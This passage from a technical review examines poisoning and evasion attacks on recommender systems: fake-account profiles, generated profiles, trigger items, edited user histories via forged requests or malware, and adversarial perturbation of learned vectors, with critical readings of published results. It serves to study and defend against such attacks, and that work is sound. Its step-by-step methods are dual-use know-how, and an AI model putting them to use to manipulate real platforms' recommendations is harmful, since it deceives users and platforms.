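| Fake users, relative to real users | Li and colleagues, basic version | Fang and colleagues, using all real users | Fang and colleagues, using 400 influential users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.4% |
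| 0.5% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 22.6% |
| 1% | 41.6% | 43.2% | 44.2% |
| 3% | 49.2% | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| 5% | 64.4% | 68.1% | 68.1% |

The last two columns are almost identical, so the influence functions contributed little on this dataset. The other changes to the method nearly tripled the effect with the fewest fake accounts, but with many fake accounts the older attack worked almost as well.

The share of fake users understates how heavily an attack can outweigh the genuine ratings of an obscure item. In this dataset, half a percent is about 58 accounts, and they raised the number of people with the target in their top ten from about 17 to about 2,600. Businesses in the dataset have only 20 ratings on average, so a typical target received nearly three fake top ratings for every genuine rating. In the one-factor example, a similar ratio of 12 fake raters to four real ones would bring the item's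 factor to 1.41, most of the way to its limit of 2.

Fang and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who saw only some of the ratings and had to guess the length of the model's vectors. Their attack still beat the imitating version of the earlier attack. Guessing the wrong length hardly changed the attack's effect, but seeing fewer ratings reduced it.

### Profiles from generative models

Another way to create believable profiles is to learn from real ones. Christakopoulou and Banerjee started with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator turns random numbers into a profile, and a discriminator learns to distinguish generated profiles from real ones.

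The generator uses a design made for images, so it represents each user's ratings of 1,682 films as a grid of 29 by 58 "pixels". Film numbers are only labels, so neighbouring cells aren't naturally related. The generator still learned to match the distribution of real ratings closely for each film.

They then adjusted the ratings of 64 of these generated users to serve the attack. They estimated the gradient by trying small changes and refitting the model. In the attacks on a single user's recommendations, they tried five patterns of change at each step, taken from the main patterns in the fake ratings, which required six refits. They rounded the ratings to whole stars whenever they evaluated the attack. The 64 accounts made up 6% of all users in the smaller of their two film datasets and 1% in the larger.

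Christakopoulou and Banerjee tried to push the film that the model ranked first for a user out of that user's top ten. They succeeded for 53 of 55 users, but each success required a separate optimization for that user and film.

Lowering a film's average predicted score among all users who hadn't rated it was much harder. The goal was a drop of at least one star, which the attack achieved for only 6 of 29 films. For another 6, the average didn't fall at all. The one-factor example suggests that this is because the changes partly cancel. Moving an item's factor down lowers its score for users whose factor is positive and raises it for users whose factor is negative. The same thing happened in the earlier attack on the user with the highest predicted score for a film. The film's average predicted score fell by 8 among the five users with the highest predictions and rose by about 6 among the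 five with the lowest, for a drop of 0.48 over all users.

For a score to fall by 8 on a five-star scale, some of the model's predictions must have been far outside the range of possible ratings. The model's penalty on large parameters was only 0.001. In another experiment, with a penalty of 0.1 and longer training, the attack was designed to lower the scores of whole groups of films, and the largest reduction was 10.9%. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but a fragile model probably explains part of the larger effect in the first.

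Later methods start from real people's profiles. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (2020) samples real users as templates, and a generator alters them into fake users while a discriminator is trained to detect the fakes. Real templates contain a coherent set of tastes, which the random and average templates lack. Its successor, *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022), uses a generator that outputs discrete ratings and is trained to produce profiles that affect the recommender as well as pass as real. The attacker doesn't know the details of the target model.

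### Following a fake rating through training

Tang and colleagues argue that the earlier optimized attacks solved the two-level problem imprecisely and so underestimated the danger. Let X̂ be the fake profiles, θ* the parameters of the model trained on them, and L_adv the loss that the attacker wants to reduce. The full gradient has two terms:

∇L_adv = ∂L_adv/∂X̂ + (∂L_adv/∂θ*) · (∂θ*/∂X̂)

The first term covers any direct effect of the fake ratings on the formula for real users' scores, and the second covers their effect through the trained parameters. In MF, fake ratings affect the scores only through training, so the first term is zero.

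Li and colleagues got a usable first term by holding the user vectors fixed and substituting the formula that expresses each item vector in terms of its ratings. In the one-factor example, this captures the target's move from 0 to 0.33 but misses the further move to 0.38, which happens because the fake user's factor also changes.

According to Tang and colleagues, all the earlier optimized attacks they examined, including those of Fang and colleagues and of Christakopoulou and Banerjee, ignored the second term. This seems unfair to Christakopoulou and Banerjee, who refitted the model for every trial change, so their estimates, though rough, included the model's response.

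Tang and colleagues compute the second term by backpropagating through the whole training run. Each training step is a differentiable function that computes new parameters from the current ones and the data. The attacker can therefore work backward from the final recommendations, through the last training step to the first, adding up the influence of the fake ratings along the way. After each update to the fake data, the method converts the data back into clicks by setting values of at least 0.2 to 1 and the rest to 0.

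This takes a lot of memory because the computer has to store the model's parameters from every training step. Going back through only the last few steps takes less. Tang and colleagues tried this on synthetic data representing 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items, training the model for 100 steps. Going back through all 100 steps put the target item in the top ten recommendations for 56.8% of real users, while going back through only the last five did so for 36.8%, about two-thirds as many.

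Tang and colleagues also designed an autoencoder that takes an item's column of the matrix as input, real and fake clicks together, so that the first term isn't zero. Adding part of the second term made the attack on this model much stronger, but computing it in full, by going back through the whole training run, was not the best choice. They suspect that a slightly wrong gradient acts like noise and helps the search escape poor solutions.

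### What carries over to an unknown model

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker knew what kind of model they were attacking. Tang and colleagues dropped that assumption in their tests on Gowalla, which has 13,100 users and 14,000 places. They optimized 131 fake users against a surrogate MF model that they trained themselves, then trained six recommenders from scratch on the combined real and fake data. The attack promoted five target places at once, and a hit means at least one of them appeared in a user's top 50.

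In the table, popular places are those in the top 5% by number of visits, and unpopular ones are in the bottom half:

| Recommender under attack | Popular targets, before → after | Unpopular targets, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MF, as in the surrogate | 10.1% → 14.1% | 0.05% → 1.8% |
| Autoencoder over items | 10.4% → 12.7% | 0.05% → 1.4% |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 11.8% → 12.5% | 0.2% → 1.8% |
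| Variational autoencoder over users | 9.6% → 16.8% | 0.3% → 1.1% |
| Metric learning | 11.6% → 16.0% | 0.2% → 1.7% |
| Item neighbourhoods | 15.0% → 25.5% | 0.7% → 1.9% |

The attack worked to some degree on every model. It barely affected neural collaborative filtering, which combines user and item vectors through a neural network, when the targets were popular items. But it affected Liang and colleagues' variational autoencoder, described earlier, more than the MF model it was built for, so using a deep network does not in itself protect a recommender. Scoring items by distance instead of an inner product, as metric learning does, also made little difference. Tang and colleagues conclude that the fake users pull the target items towards real users in the space of latent factors, which improves the items' scores under both distance and inner product.

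The largest rise came in the neighbourhood method, the only recommender without latent factors. It measures how much the sets of users who visited two places overlap. This suggests that the attack transfers by changing which items occur together in the data, since all six models learn from that in some way. However, attacks built on the other surrogates were often much weaker against the neighbourhood method.

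Tang and colleagues say that unpopular items are much harder to promote, which is true for most of the models when gains are measured in percentage points. In relative terms, though, the unpopular targets gained far more, rising over thirtyfold in the MF model compared with about 40% for popular ones. An item with few genuine ratings is easy to move, as in the one-factor example, but it starts a long way from most people's top 50. For someone selling an unknown product, reaching nearly 2% of users instead of almost none may still be worthwhile.

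The Gowalla tests only partly support the claim that precise gradients matter. The attack above, which backpropagates through 10% of the training steps, was usually much stronger than one using Li and colleagues' approximation, but the two surrogates were also trained differently, so the gradient may not explain the whole gap. With the item autoencoder as the surrogate, backpropagating through 10% of the steps transferred no better in most cases than using the first term alone, which suggests that an attack can fit its surrogate more closely without doing more harm to a different model.

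### Ten accounts instead of a hundred

Mao and colleagues say that attacks typically need fake accounts equal to at least 1% of users to have a noticeable effect, or 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. They designed IndirectAD to work with 0.1% or 0.05%.

The results of Fang and colleagues at 0.3% and 0.5% don't fit that claim. A likely reason is that the models treat blanks differently. Fang and colleagues attacked an MF model that learns only from existing ratings, so a few dozen fake ratings can outweigh an obscure item's genuine ones. Tang and colleagues, and later Mao and colleagues, used an MF model that learns from clicks and counts each blank as a weak 0. Suppose the item in the one-factor example also had 10,000 blanks from users with factor 1, and each filled entry counted 20 times as much as a blank. One fake rating would then move the item's factor to 0.004 instead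 of 0.33.

IndirectAD gets around this by using a second item that the intended audience can easily be led to like, which Mao and colleagues call the trigger. The fake profiles promote the trigger and also contain the target, so the model learns to associate the two and recommends the target to people who seem likely to want the trigger.

The name comes from Trojan attacks on image classifiers, in which a pattern hidden in an image makes the classifier output a label the attacker chose. The resemblance is loose, since nobody has to present the trigger to the trained recommender. The trigger works more like the selected items in the segment template, except that an optimization chooses it. For each candidate item, the method takes one step towards promoting that item in a surrogate model, then keeps the candidate whose loss falls the most. It then optimizes the fake profiles with equal weight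 on trigger and target.

Mao and colleagues built the attack from half of each dataset's users, with MF as the surrogate, and tested it on models trained with all of them. On Amazon book data with 21,965 users, the larger budget was ten fake accounts and the smaller was five. The intended audience was a cluster of users with similar histories, and the target was a moderately popular book. The table shows the percentage of that audience with the target in their top 20:

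| Recommender under attack | No attack | Tang and colleagues, 10 accounts | IndirectAD, 10 accounts | IndirectAD, 5 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF | 0 | 0 | 1.14% | 0.38% |
| Autoencoder over items | 0 | 0 | 0.76% | 0.10% |
| Variational autoencoder over users | 0 | 0.10% | 0.76% | 0.48% |

Every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/1,050, so the best result, 1.14%, looks like 12 hits among 1,050 users. That would mean ten fake accounts reached about 12 real users, which is reasonable for so few accounts, but the effect is far weaker than those in the Yelp experiments.

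It is also unclear how much IndirectAD improves on the older attack by Tang and colleagues. With ten accounts and a random third of all users as the audience, Mao and colleagues report 0.40% for IndirectAD and zero for the older attack. A later test in the same paper, apparently with the same data, model and type of audience, gives 0.74% and 0.31%. With five accounts, that later test gives 0.19% and 0.15%, and the margins of error overlap. IndirectAD seems stronger with ten accounts, by a factor of two or more, but the evidence that it is still stronger with five is poor.

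The results on MovieLens 1M, where attacks were limited to three fake accounts or one, are even harder to interpret. With one fake account, the target reached 6.2% of the audience in the MF model. But it reached 5.4% and 5.8% in two measurements without an attack, so part of the apparent gain could be ordinary variation between runs.

Choosing the trigger well helped. On the book data with ten accounts, a simpler rule picked the item that the intended audience already ranked higher than other users did. It gave 0.53% for MF, about half the optimized choice's result but still more than the direct attack's. Going through a second item therefore seems to account for much of the benefit.

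In both sets of transfer experiments, the surrogate and the model under attack learned from the same pool of users. Tang and colleagues gave the attacker the real training data because much user feedback is public, and Mao and colleagues used half of the same dataset. The experiments show that an attack can succeed even when the attacker is wrong about the model, but not how well it works when the attacker has to use ratings from a different platform. Mao and colleagues expect their attack to transfer less well in that case.

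## Altering the history of an existing user

An attacker who can alter a real user's history can affect an autoencoder or a sequence model immediately, whereas one with fake accounts has to wait for the model to be retrained. The model's parameters stay fixed while its input changes slightly, so this is the closest equivalent to an adversarial image. Researchers call it profile pollution, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses it as its example of an evasion attack. Until the next retraining, it changes only the recommendations of the user whose history was altered.

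Some researchers also use the name "profile pollution" for a kind of poisoning attack. Du, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function*, and Su, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Potent but Stealthy*, edit real users' histories in the training data and then retrain the model. Their results aren't comparable with those of attacks that edit the input to a model that has already been trained.

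### Getting write access

An attacker can alter a user's history through cross-site request forgery. The victim visits a page that the attacker controls, and the page makes the victim's browser send a request to a site where the victim is logged in. The site logs the request as the victim's own action, such as viewing a video. In *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues showed that third parties could use pollution attacks to make popular web services, including YouTube, Amazon and Google, display chosen content more prominently. Malware on the victim's device can also alter the user's history.

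Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, point out that the attack is hard to carry out at scale because it relies on forged requests. It also can't affect recommendations that depend only on the item being viewed, since an item has no history to edit.

A forged view normally goes at the end of the history, because the site records it as happening now. To replace an older entry, the attacker would also have to delete it. A forged request also doesn't let the attacker read the existing history, which the gradient methods below need. Yue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, assume that malware provides access to the history and leave the details to security researchers.

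### From a gradient to a real item

An item's ID has no gradient, but the vector that the model looks up for it does. Yue and colleagues use that vector to choose which items to append to a history:

1. Append the target item as a placeholder and look up the vectors for the whole history.
2. Compute a loss that is low when the model predicts the target as the next item, and backpropagate it to the placeholder's vector.
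3. Move that vector by ε against the sign of the gradient. The result usually isn't the vector of any real item.
4. Find the ten real items whose vectors point in the most similar direction, as measured by cosine similarity.
5. Try each of the ten in the placeholder's position and keep the one that gives the target the highest score.
6. Repeat from step 1 until the history has reached its planned length.

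*Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders* (Yue, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) adapts this method to replace existing items. The attack computes the gradient at every position and edits the one or two positions where the gradient is largest. It replaces the old item with the one closest to the moved vector, among items whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the old item's, and doesn't try any other candidates.

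A small example shows what can go wrong in the replacement step. Suppose a model averages the vectors of the ten items in a history and scores each candidate by an inner product with that average. The attacker wants to promote T = (0.2, 1.0) by replacing B = (0.8, 0.2). The gradient of T's score with respect to B's vector is T/10, or (0.02, 0.10). Both entries are positive, so with ε = 1 the sign step moves B's vector to (1.8, 1.2). The catalogue offers two possible replacements, C and D:

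| Vector in B's place | Cosine similarity to the moved vector | Rise in the target's score |
|---|---|---|
| (1.8, 1.2), not a real item | 1 | 0.120 |
| C = (0.9, 0.4) | 0.99 | 0.022 |
| D = (0.3, 0.9) | 0.79 | 0.060 |

Choosing the nearest item, C, loses 82% of the calculated effect. The model is linear, so the gradient is exact and the whole loss comes from the replacement. Trying both items, as in step 5 of the 2021 method, would show that D works better.

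This is partly because the sign function changes both coordinates by the same amount, although the gradient is five times as large in the second. Moving the same distance along the gradient would give (1.08, 1.59), which is closer in direction to D.

The HotFlip calculation described earlier does not need the imaginary item. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between each real item's vector and B's, which in this example gives exactly the rises for C and D in the table. It takes about as much computation as the search for the nearest item, since both compare one vector with the whole catalogue. In a model with attention layers, the result is only an estimate, so the attacker would still need to try the best candidates.

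In the example, the similarity limit rules out replacing B with T itself. That swap would raise T's score by 0.068, more than C or D would, but T's cosine similarity with B is only 0.43, which is too low, while D's is 0.54, just high enough to pass.

### What one or two replacements did

The 2022 experiments attacked four sequence models whose parameters the attacker knew. The table gives the results for SASRec, the attention model described earlier. One attack tried to lower accuracy on the item that each user really chose next, and a separate attack tried to promote a target item. All scores are nDCG at 10:

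| Dataset | Average history | Items replaced | Accuracy, before → after | Target item, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 165 | 2 | 0.546 → 0.144 | 0.092 → 0.236 |
| Amazon Beauty | 9 | 1 | 0.325 → 0.185 | 0.072 → 0.187 |
| Steam (games) | 13 | 1 | 0.599 → 0.407 | 0.093 → 0.179 |
| MovieLens 20M | 144 | 1 | 0.762 → 0.640 | 0.104 → 0.139 |
| LastFM (music) | 9,739 | 1 | 0.679 → 0.589 | 0.103 → 0.191 |

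On LastFM the model uses only the last 50 items of a history, so the single edit changed one of those 50. The attacker can lower accuracy without knowing what the user will choose next, because the method pushes the model away from its own top prediction.

Yue and colleagues suggest that dense datasets, in which users have rated a larger share of the items, are generally more robust. LastFM, the densest of the five, fits this pattern, but MovieLens 1M, the second densest, lost the most accuracy, 74%. It was also the only dataset where the attacker made two edits, which may explain some of the difference.

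They also trained models to resist the attack by mixing the vectors of several items at some positions in the history. When the mixtures were chosen to do the most harm, SASRec's loss on MovieLens 1M fell from 0.402 to 0.228.

### Attacking through a copied model

In the 2021 experiments, the attacker had neither the model's parameters nor any training data. The attacker started a history with a random item, queried the recommender for a list, added an item from that list to the history and repeated the process. The attacker then trained a surrogate model to reproduce the order of the recommended items. With 5,000 such histories, the surrogate and the original shared 57% of their top ten items on average, compared with 45% when the histories were random.

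Yue and colleagues count each history as one query, but the recommender has to return a new list after every item. On MovieLens 1M, where the generated histories had 200 items, generating 5,000 of them would require about a million lists, which a platform could well notice.

The quality of the copy mattered more on sparse data. Against NARM, a recurrent network with attention, attacks computed on the copy were 95% as effective as those computed on the original for MovieLens 1M, but only 66% as effective for Steam and 56% for Beauty.

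On Steam, appending two games raised the target's nDCG at 10 from 0.070 to 0.381, about the score of an item ranked fifth for every user. However, the test ranked each item against only 100 random others, and fifth out of 101 corresponds to roughly 500th in the full catalogue of 13,046 games. The attack clearly raised the target's ranking a lot, but the score doesn't show how many people would have seen it.

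The target's popularity made a large difference when the attacker could add only a few items. In SASRec, appending ten films raised the score for targets among the least popular fifth of films on MovieLens 1M from 0.008 to 0.760. Appending two games raised the score for the equivalent targets on Steam from 0 to 0.160. In BERT4Rec, a related model that uses context from both directions, the score for unpopular games on Steam stayed at 0.

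### Autoencoders and language models

Attacking an autoencoder requires no search for the nearest item, because each position in its input already represents a real item and the gradient can rank the possible edits directly. Work on autoencoders has concentrated on other kinds of perturbation, though. *Adversarial Collaborative Auto-encoder for Top-N Recommendation* (2018) adds noise inside the collaborative denoising autoencoder and finds the model most sensitive to noise in the decoder, which no user could cause by clicking on items.

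Language-model recommenders take the user's history as text. *CheatAgent* (2025) uses a language-model agent to attack systems including TALLRec, whose prompt contains the user's likes and dislikes and a question about whether the user will like a particular film. An attacker can edit such a history by changing words in the prompt, without any item vectors.

*Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) describes an attack that alters a person's history to find out whether their data is among the examples in the recommender's prompt. The attacker replaces randomly chosen items in the history with dissimilar ones, sends the edited history to the recommender and compares the new recommendations with the old. Replacing more items did not always make the attack stronger.

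### Editing histories before training

Du and colleagues attribute part of the weakness of gradient methods to the replacement step, since the ideal item may not exist in the catalogue. They suspect this is why unpopular targets, which have few close neighbours, are hard to promote. Their own method considers only real items and uses influence functions to estimate how appending each one to a training history would change the retrained model.

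This mostly didn't help, which suggests that the missing ideal item wasn't the main problem. In 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, targets in the least popular fifth had an nDCG@10 of 0.014 or less after the attack. The exception was SASRec on MovieLens 1M, where it rose from 0.008 to 0.121.

The method did better with popular targets, but the comparison with older work is doubtful. For NARM and SASRec on LastFM and MovieLens 20M, the figures given for the 2022 replacement method are identical to those in the 2022 paper, which were obtained by making edits without retraining the models. The attacker also adds items to every user's training history, which requires far more access than registering some fake accounts.

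Su and colleagues edit only some of the training histories and always insert the target itself, so they don't need to search for a nearest item. They use reinforcement learning to choose which entries to replace, favouring places where the target will sit among items unlike it, so that the retrained model learns to recommend the target after many different kinds of item. On MovieLens 1M, the attack raised the share of users with a moderately popular target in NARM's top ten from 1.7% to 14.3%, compared with 10.3% for the 2022 method. For unpopular targets, the share rose from 0 to 4.5%.

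To conceal the attack, a penalty discourages edits that change a history too much. In a separate test, removing the penalty raised the hit rate from 1.57% to 2.71%, so concealment lowered the hit rate by about 40%. But the full method reached 14.3% in the main experiment, which seems to use the same model and dataset, so the effect of the penalty is easier to believe than the absolute figures.

### Whether the edited history still means the same thing

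An image classifier that changes its answer when a little noise is added to a picture of a panda has made a mistake. A recommender that responds to an edited history has made a mistake if the right answer depends on what the user likes, but not if it depends on the recorded history. The user gets worse recommendations because of clicks someone else made. But the model has only the record, so if a history now ends with ten horror films, recommending another one is a sensible response to false data.

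This applies especially to the 2021 attack, which adds items at the end of the history. Sequence models are meant to respond to recent behaviour, and the attack searches for items whose vectors lie close to the target's. A model that ignored two new purchases after nine earlier ones would also be slow to adapt to a real change of taste. Better protection against forged requests would address the cause more directly than making the model less responsive.

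The 2022 results are better evidence that the fault lies in the model itself. The edits changed two films out of about 165, and the test was still whether the model predicted what the person chose next. SASRec's accuracy on MovieLens 1M fell from 0.546 to 0.545 when Yue and colleagues used close neighbours as the replacements, and to 0.144 when they used the calculated ones. However, swapping in close neighbours was probably also a smaller change. A fairer comparison would use random films about as far from the originals as the calculated replacements.

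The similarity limit isn't enough either, because it relies on the attacked model's own vectors. Two films can have similar vectors because the same people watched both, even if one is a cartoon and the other a thriller. Yue and colleagues note that recommendation data has no equivalent of synonyms. Su and colleagues' penalty has the same weakness, since it measures change with the recommender's own encoder. In *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Zhang et al. (2026) argue that choosing items by the closeness of their vectors often produces inconsistent behaviour that modern defences can easily detect.

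Giving the edited histories to a different type of recommender would provide an independent check. If the second recommender still predicted each person's next choice, the edited history still held enough information about that person's tastes, and the attacked model's changed prediction was an error. If the second recommender also failed, the edits might have removed that information, or the attack might have transferred to it.

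## Perturbing the learned user and item vectors

Fake profiles change an MF model's vectors indirectly, through retraining. He et al. instead added noise directly to a trained model's vectors to measure how much the ranking could worsen if every vector moved a short distance in the worst direction.

Let Θ be the full set of user and item vectors, and let Δ be a set of changes, with one small vector for each user and each item. The perturbation is the solution to

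maximize L_BPR(Θ + Δ) over all Δ in which no vector is longer than ε

where L_BPR is the BPR loss and length means the L2 norm. (He and colleagues also call the limit a "max-norm constraint", a name that usually means a limit on each coordinate. For vectors of 64 numbers, the two limits can differ by a factor of eight.)

An exact solution is impractical because the score multiplies two vectors that are both changing, and the loss is a curved function of the scores. He and colleagues therefore use the straight-slope shortcut from the image attack. They compute the gradient Γ of the loss with respect to the changes, then move each vector the full distance ε along its own part of that gradient:

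Δ_adv = ε · Γ / ‖Γ‖

For a single triple (u, i, j), the perturbation reverses the BPR training step described earlier. It moves q_j in the direction of p_u, q_i in the opposite direction, and p_u in the direction of q_j − q_i. Each part of the gradient also contains the factor 1 − σ(m), where m = ŷ_ui − ŷ_uj is the margin.

### Flipping the two-item example

In the earlier example, item i outscored item j by 1.0 to 0.9. With ε = 0.05, the perturbation changes the three vectors as follows:

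| Vector | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_u | (1.000, 0.500) | (−0.035, +0.035) | (0.965, 0.535) |
| q_i | (0.800, 0.400) | (−0.045, −0.022) | (0.755, 0.378) |
| q_j | (0.600, 0.600) | (+0.045, +0.022) | (0.645, 0.622) |

Item i now scores 0.931 and item j scores 0.955, so the margin has fallen from 0.1 to about −0.024 and item j ranks above item i. Each vector moved by only 4% to 6% of its length.

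The item vectors account for most of this. Moving either one by 0.05 cuts the margin by 0.056, because the score multiplies the shift by the user's vector, which has a length of 1.12. Moving the user's vector by the same amount cuts the margin by only 0.014, because the shift changes both scores and the margin depends only on the difference between the two item vectors, which has a length of 0.28.

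In a real model, each vector belongs to many triples but can move only once, so its shift is a compromise between them. Each triple is weighted by 1 − σ(m), which is 0.475 for a margin of 0.1 and 0.007 for a margin of 5, so the perturbation concentrates on pairs that the model only just ranks correctly.

### Why random noise does less

As a baseline, He and colleagues added random noise of the same size to each vector. Most of this noise is in directions that barely affect the margin. In K dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 1/√K along any particular line, which is 1/8 for the 64 factors they used.

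Suppose the vectors in the example had 64 numbers each, with the same lengths and the same margin of 0.1. The calculated noise would still cut the margin by about 0.126. Random noise on all three vectors would typically shift it up or down by about 0.010, a tenth of the margin, because the three shifts are independent and partly cancel. Random noise would therefore almost never flip the order.

This geometry applies to any MF model with 64 factors, however well it generalizes. A large gap between the effects of adversarial and random noise is therefore weak evidence that something went wrong in training.

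### What He and colleagues measured

He and colleagues hid one interaction per user, ranked every item missing from that user's training data, and computed nDCG over the top 100. To calculate the noise, they paired each observed interaction with one randomly drawn unobserved item.

On Gowalla, with 54,156 users and 52,400 places, calculated noise at ε = 0.4 lowered nDCG by 21.2% and random noise lowered it by 1.6%, a ratio of about 13. At ε = 1, calculated noise lowered nDCG by 55.4%, and Anelli and colleagues put the loss from random noise at about 10%, so the ratio fell to between 5 and 6. Some decline in the ratio is inevitable because nDCG cannot fall by more than 100%.

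A separate set of measurements covers all three of their datasets:

| Dataset | Share of cells filled | nDCG before | Loss at ε = 0.5 | Loss at ε = 1 | Loss at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 0.27% | 0.089 | 9.5% | 25.1% | 55.7% |
| Yelp | 0.11% | 0.042 | 22.1% | 42.7% | 63.8% |
| Gowalla | 0.04% | 0.188 | 26.3% | 53.0% | 78.0% |

The loss for Gowalla at ε = 1 is 53.0% here and 55.4% in the paper's text. He et al. don't explain the difference, but a different random sample of unobserved items could account for it.

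Later surveys quote the two figures for ε = 0.4 without giving the dataset or the budget. These details matter because the loss on Pinterest was only 9.5% at a slightly larger budget. Ge and colleagues quote the figures once. Deldjoo and colleagues quote them twice, crediting them first to He and colleagues and then to *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System* (2019), a paper on image-based recommenders by some of the same people, so a reader could easily mistake one experiment for two that agreed.

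Whether these budgets are small depends on how long the vectors are. He and colleagues plot the overall size of the user and item tables for Yelp on an axis from 600 to 1,800. If the plotted number is the sum of the two tables' lengths, with each table treated as one long vector, a typical user or item vector has a length of about 2 to 6, and a budget of 0.5 would change it by roughly 9% to 27%. If the plotted number is instead a sum of squares, a typical vector is shorter than 0.2 and the noise would be larger than the vector itself, which is hard to reconcile with how little harm random noise did. Under either interpretation, the relative change is much larger than the one in the panda image, which was 0.4% of the pixel range.

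### Does the damage show overfitting?

When nDCG on the hidden items fell by 55.4%, accuracy on the training triples fell by only 5.1%. He et al. take this as further evidence that the model overfitted, learning a complicated function that fits the training data but generalizes badly.

The two measures aren't comparable, though. Training accuracy is the share of triples in which the chosen item outscores one random unobserved item, whereas a hidden item counts towards nDCG only if it ranks in the top 100 of about 52,400. An item that outscores 99.9% of the catalogue ranks about 53rd, but one that outscores 95% ranks about 2,600th and adds nothing. A small fall in pairwise accuracy could therefore remove most of the nDCG even if the model handled new data as well as old. Measuring pairwise accuracy on the hidden items too would have distinguished the two explanations.

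Better evidence for overfitting comes from what happens when the model trains against such noise, since that also improved its accuracy on undisturbed vectors.

### Taking many steps

Anelli and colleagues replaced the single step with the multi-step method from the image attacks. They set ε to 0.5 and the step length to ε/4, and tested MF models with 64 factors on MovieLens 1M and on LastFM data with 2,847 users and 33,164 items. One version started from the trained vectors and the other from a random point near them, but the starting point made no clear difference.

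On LastFM, nDCG at 10 fell from 0.2033 to 0.1216 after a single step of the older method, and to 0.0080 after 25 of the smaller steps. Anelli and colleagues describe the second result as an impact 15 times stronger. This is the ratio of 0.1216 to 0.0080, so it compares the accuracy that remained. The single step reduced accuracy by 40% and the 25 steps reduced it by 96%, which is about 2.4 times as much. The largest possible ratio on this measure is about 2.5, which would require reducing nDCG to zero.

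On MovieLens 1M, the single step lowered nDCG from 0.0447 to 0.0368, and the multi-step method lowered it to 0.0172, averaged over different numbers of steps. The multi-step method's loss was 3.5 times as large, but the same way of counting understates this difference because it compares the remaining accuracy, which differs by a factor of two.

Anelli and colleagues also say that after about 25 steps the LastFM model performed like a random recommender and had lost all the information it had learned about individual users. But a random list from 33,164 items would have an expected nDCG of about 0.00014, and the perturbed model's nDCG was 0.0080, nearly 60 times as high. The two values would be hard to tell apart on the paper's graph, whose axis goes up to 0.25.

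The variety of the recommendations also differed from chance. Before the perturbation, all users' top-ten lists together contained 6,220 different items. After about 25 steps they contained 10,928, whereas random lists would contain about 19,000. After many more steps the number fell to 1,948, apparently because the model had begun recommending the same few items to everyone.

Some of the accuracy that survived may have come from recommending popular items more than from matching personal taste. The conference version of the study, Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues' *MSAP* (2021), sorts items into four groups by popularity. On MovieLens 1M, the multi-step method with a random start cut nDCG from 0.300 to 0.178 for the most popular group and to 0.000 for the other three. On LastFM, even the most popular group fell from 0.092 to 0.002.

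### The two methods had different budgets

The formulas Anelli and colleagues print apply ε differently in the two methods, although they present these results as a comparison at a fixed budget. In the single-step method, each vector moves a distance of ε. In the multi-step method, each coordinate may change by up to ε, which would allow a vector of 64 numbers to move up to 8ε. Each step has a length of ε/4, so 25 steps could move it up to 6.25ε. At ε = 0.5, that is about 3.1, compared with 0.5 for the single step. The conference version has the same formulas and the same LastFM results.

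In the two-item example, one step at ε = 0.05 brings the margin to −0.024. Many steps that keep each vector's total movement within a length of 0.05 bring it barely further, to −0.025. Many steps that limit only each coordinate to 0.05 bring it to −0.070. Almost all of the apparent advantage of taking many steps comes from this looser limit, even though with two factors it lets a vector move only 1.4 times as far.

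Recomputing the gradient should help more in a real model, where thousands of triples share vectors and the slope changes as they all move. But another result from Anelli and colleagues suggests that the gain may be modest. They found that 25 steps with ε at about 0.1 did as much damage as one step with ε = 0.5, and concluded that the multi-step method needs only a fifth of the budget. However, with ε = 0.1, those 25 steps can cover a distance of 0.625, slightly more than the single step's 0.5, so the damage would be roughly equal if only distance mattered.

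The steps may not all point the same way, so the vectors may have ended up closer to their starting points than these maximum distances. Anelli and colleagues don't report how far they moved. They also kept the single step at 0.5, although He and colleagues had found that lengthening it from 0.5 to 2 tripled the loss on Gowalla. A fair test would pull each vector back to within ε of its starting point after every step. The experiments show that a larger perturbation can nearly destroy an MF model's accuracy, but until someone runs this test, we won't know how much better many steps are than one of the same total length.

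### Denser data, smaller losses

To see which datasets are most vulnerable, Anelli and colleagues made ten smaller, increasingly dense versions of each by removing users and items with too few interactions, raising the minimum from 10 to 100. On MovieLens 1M, the multi-step perturbation lowered nDCG by 43.8% when 5.1% of the matrix's cells were filled and by 28.9% when 13.9% were.

The datasets in He et al. follow the same pattern. Pinterest, the densest, lost the least at every budget, and Gowalla, the sparsest, lost the most. Three datasets can't establish a trend, especially as they also differ in size and subject.

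Anelli and colleagues suggest that denser data ties users and items together more closely, which makes the model more robust. But removing the rarest items also shrinks the catalogue, so fewer other items could push a hidden item out of the top ten. They found that the damage grew with the number of users multiplied by the number of items, which fits this explanation equally well. Density and size change together in their smaller datasets, so the experiments can't separate the two effects.

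Vector length could also matter. An item with many interactions gets more training updates and may end up with a longer vector, so a fixed ε would change it proportionally less. That would also explain why accuracy held up best on the most popular films in MovieLens 1M. Scaling ε to each vector's length would test this.

### Ordinary updates go the other way

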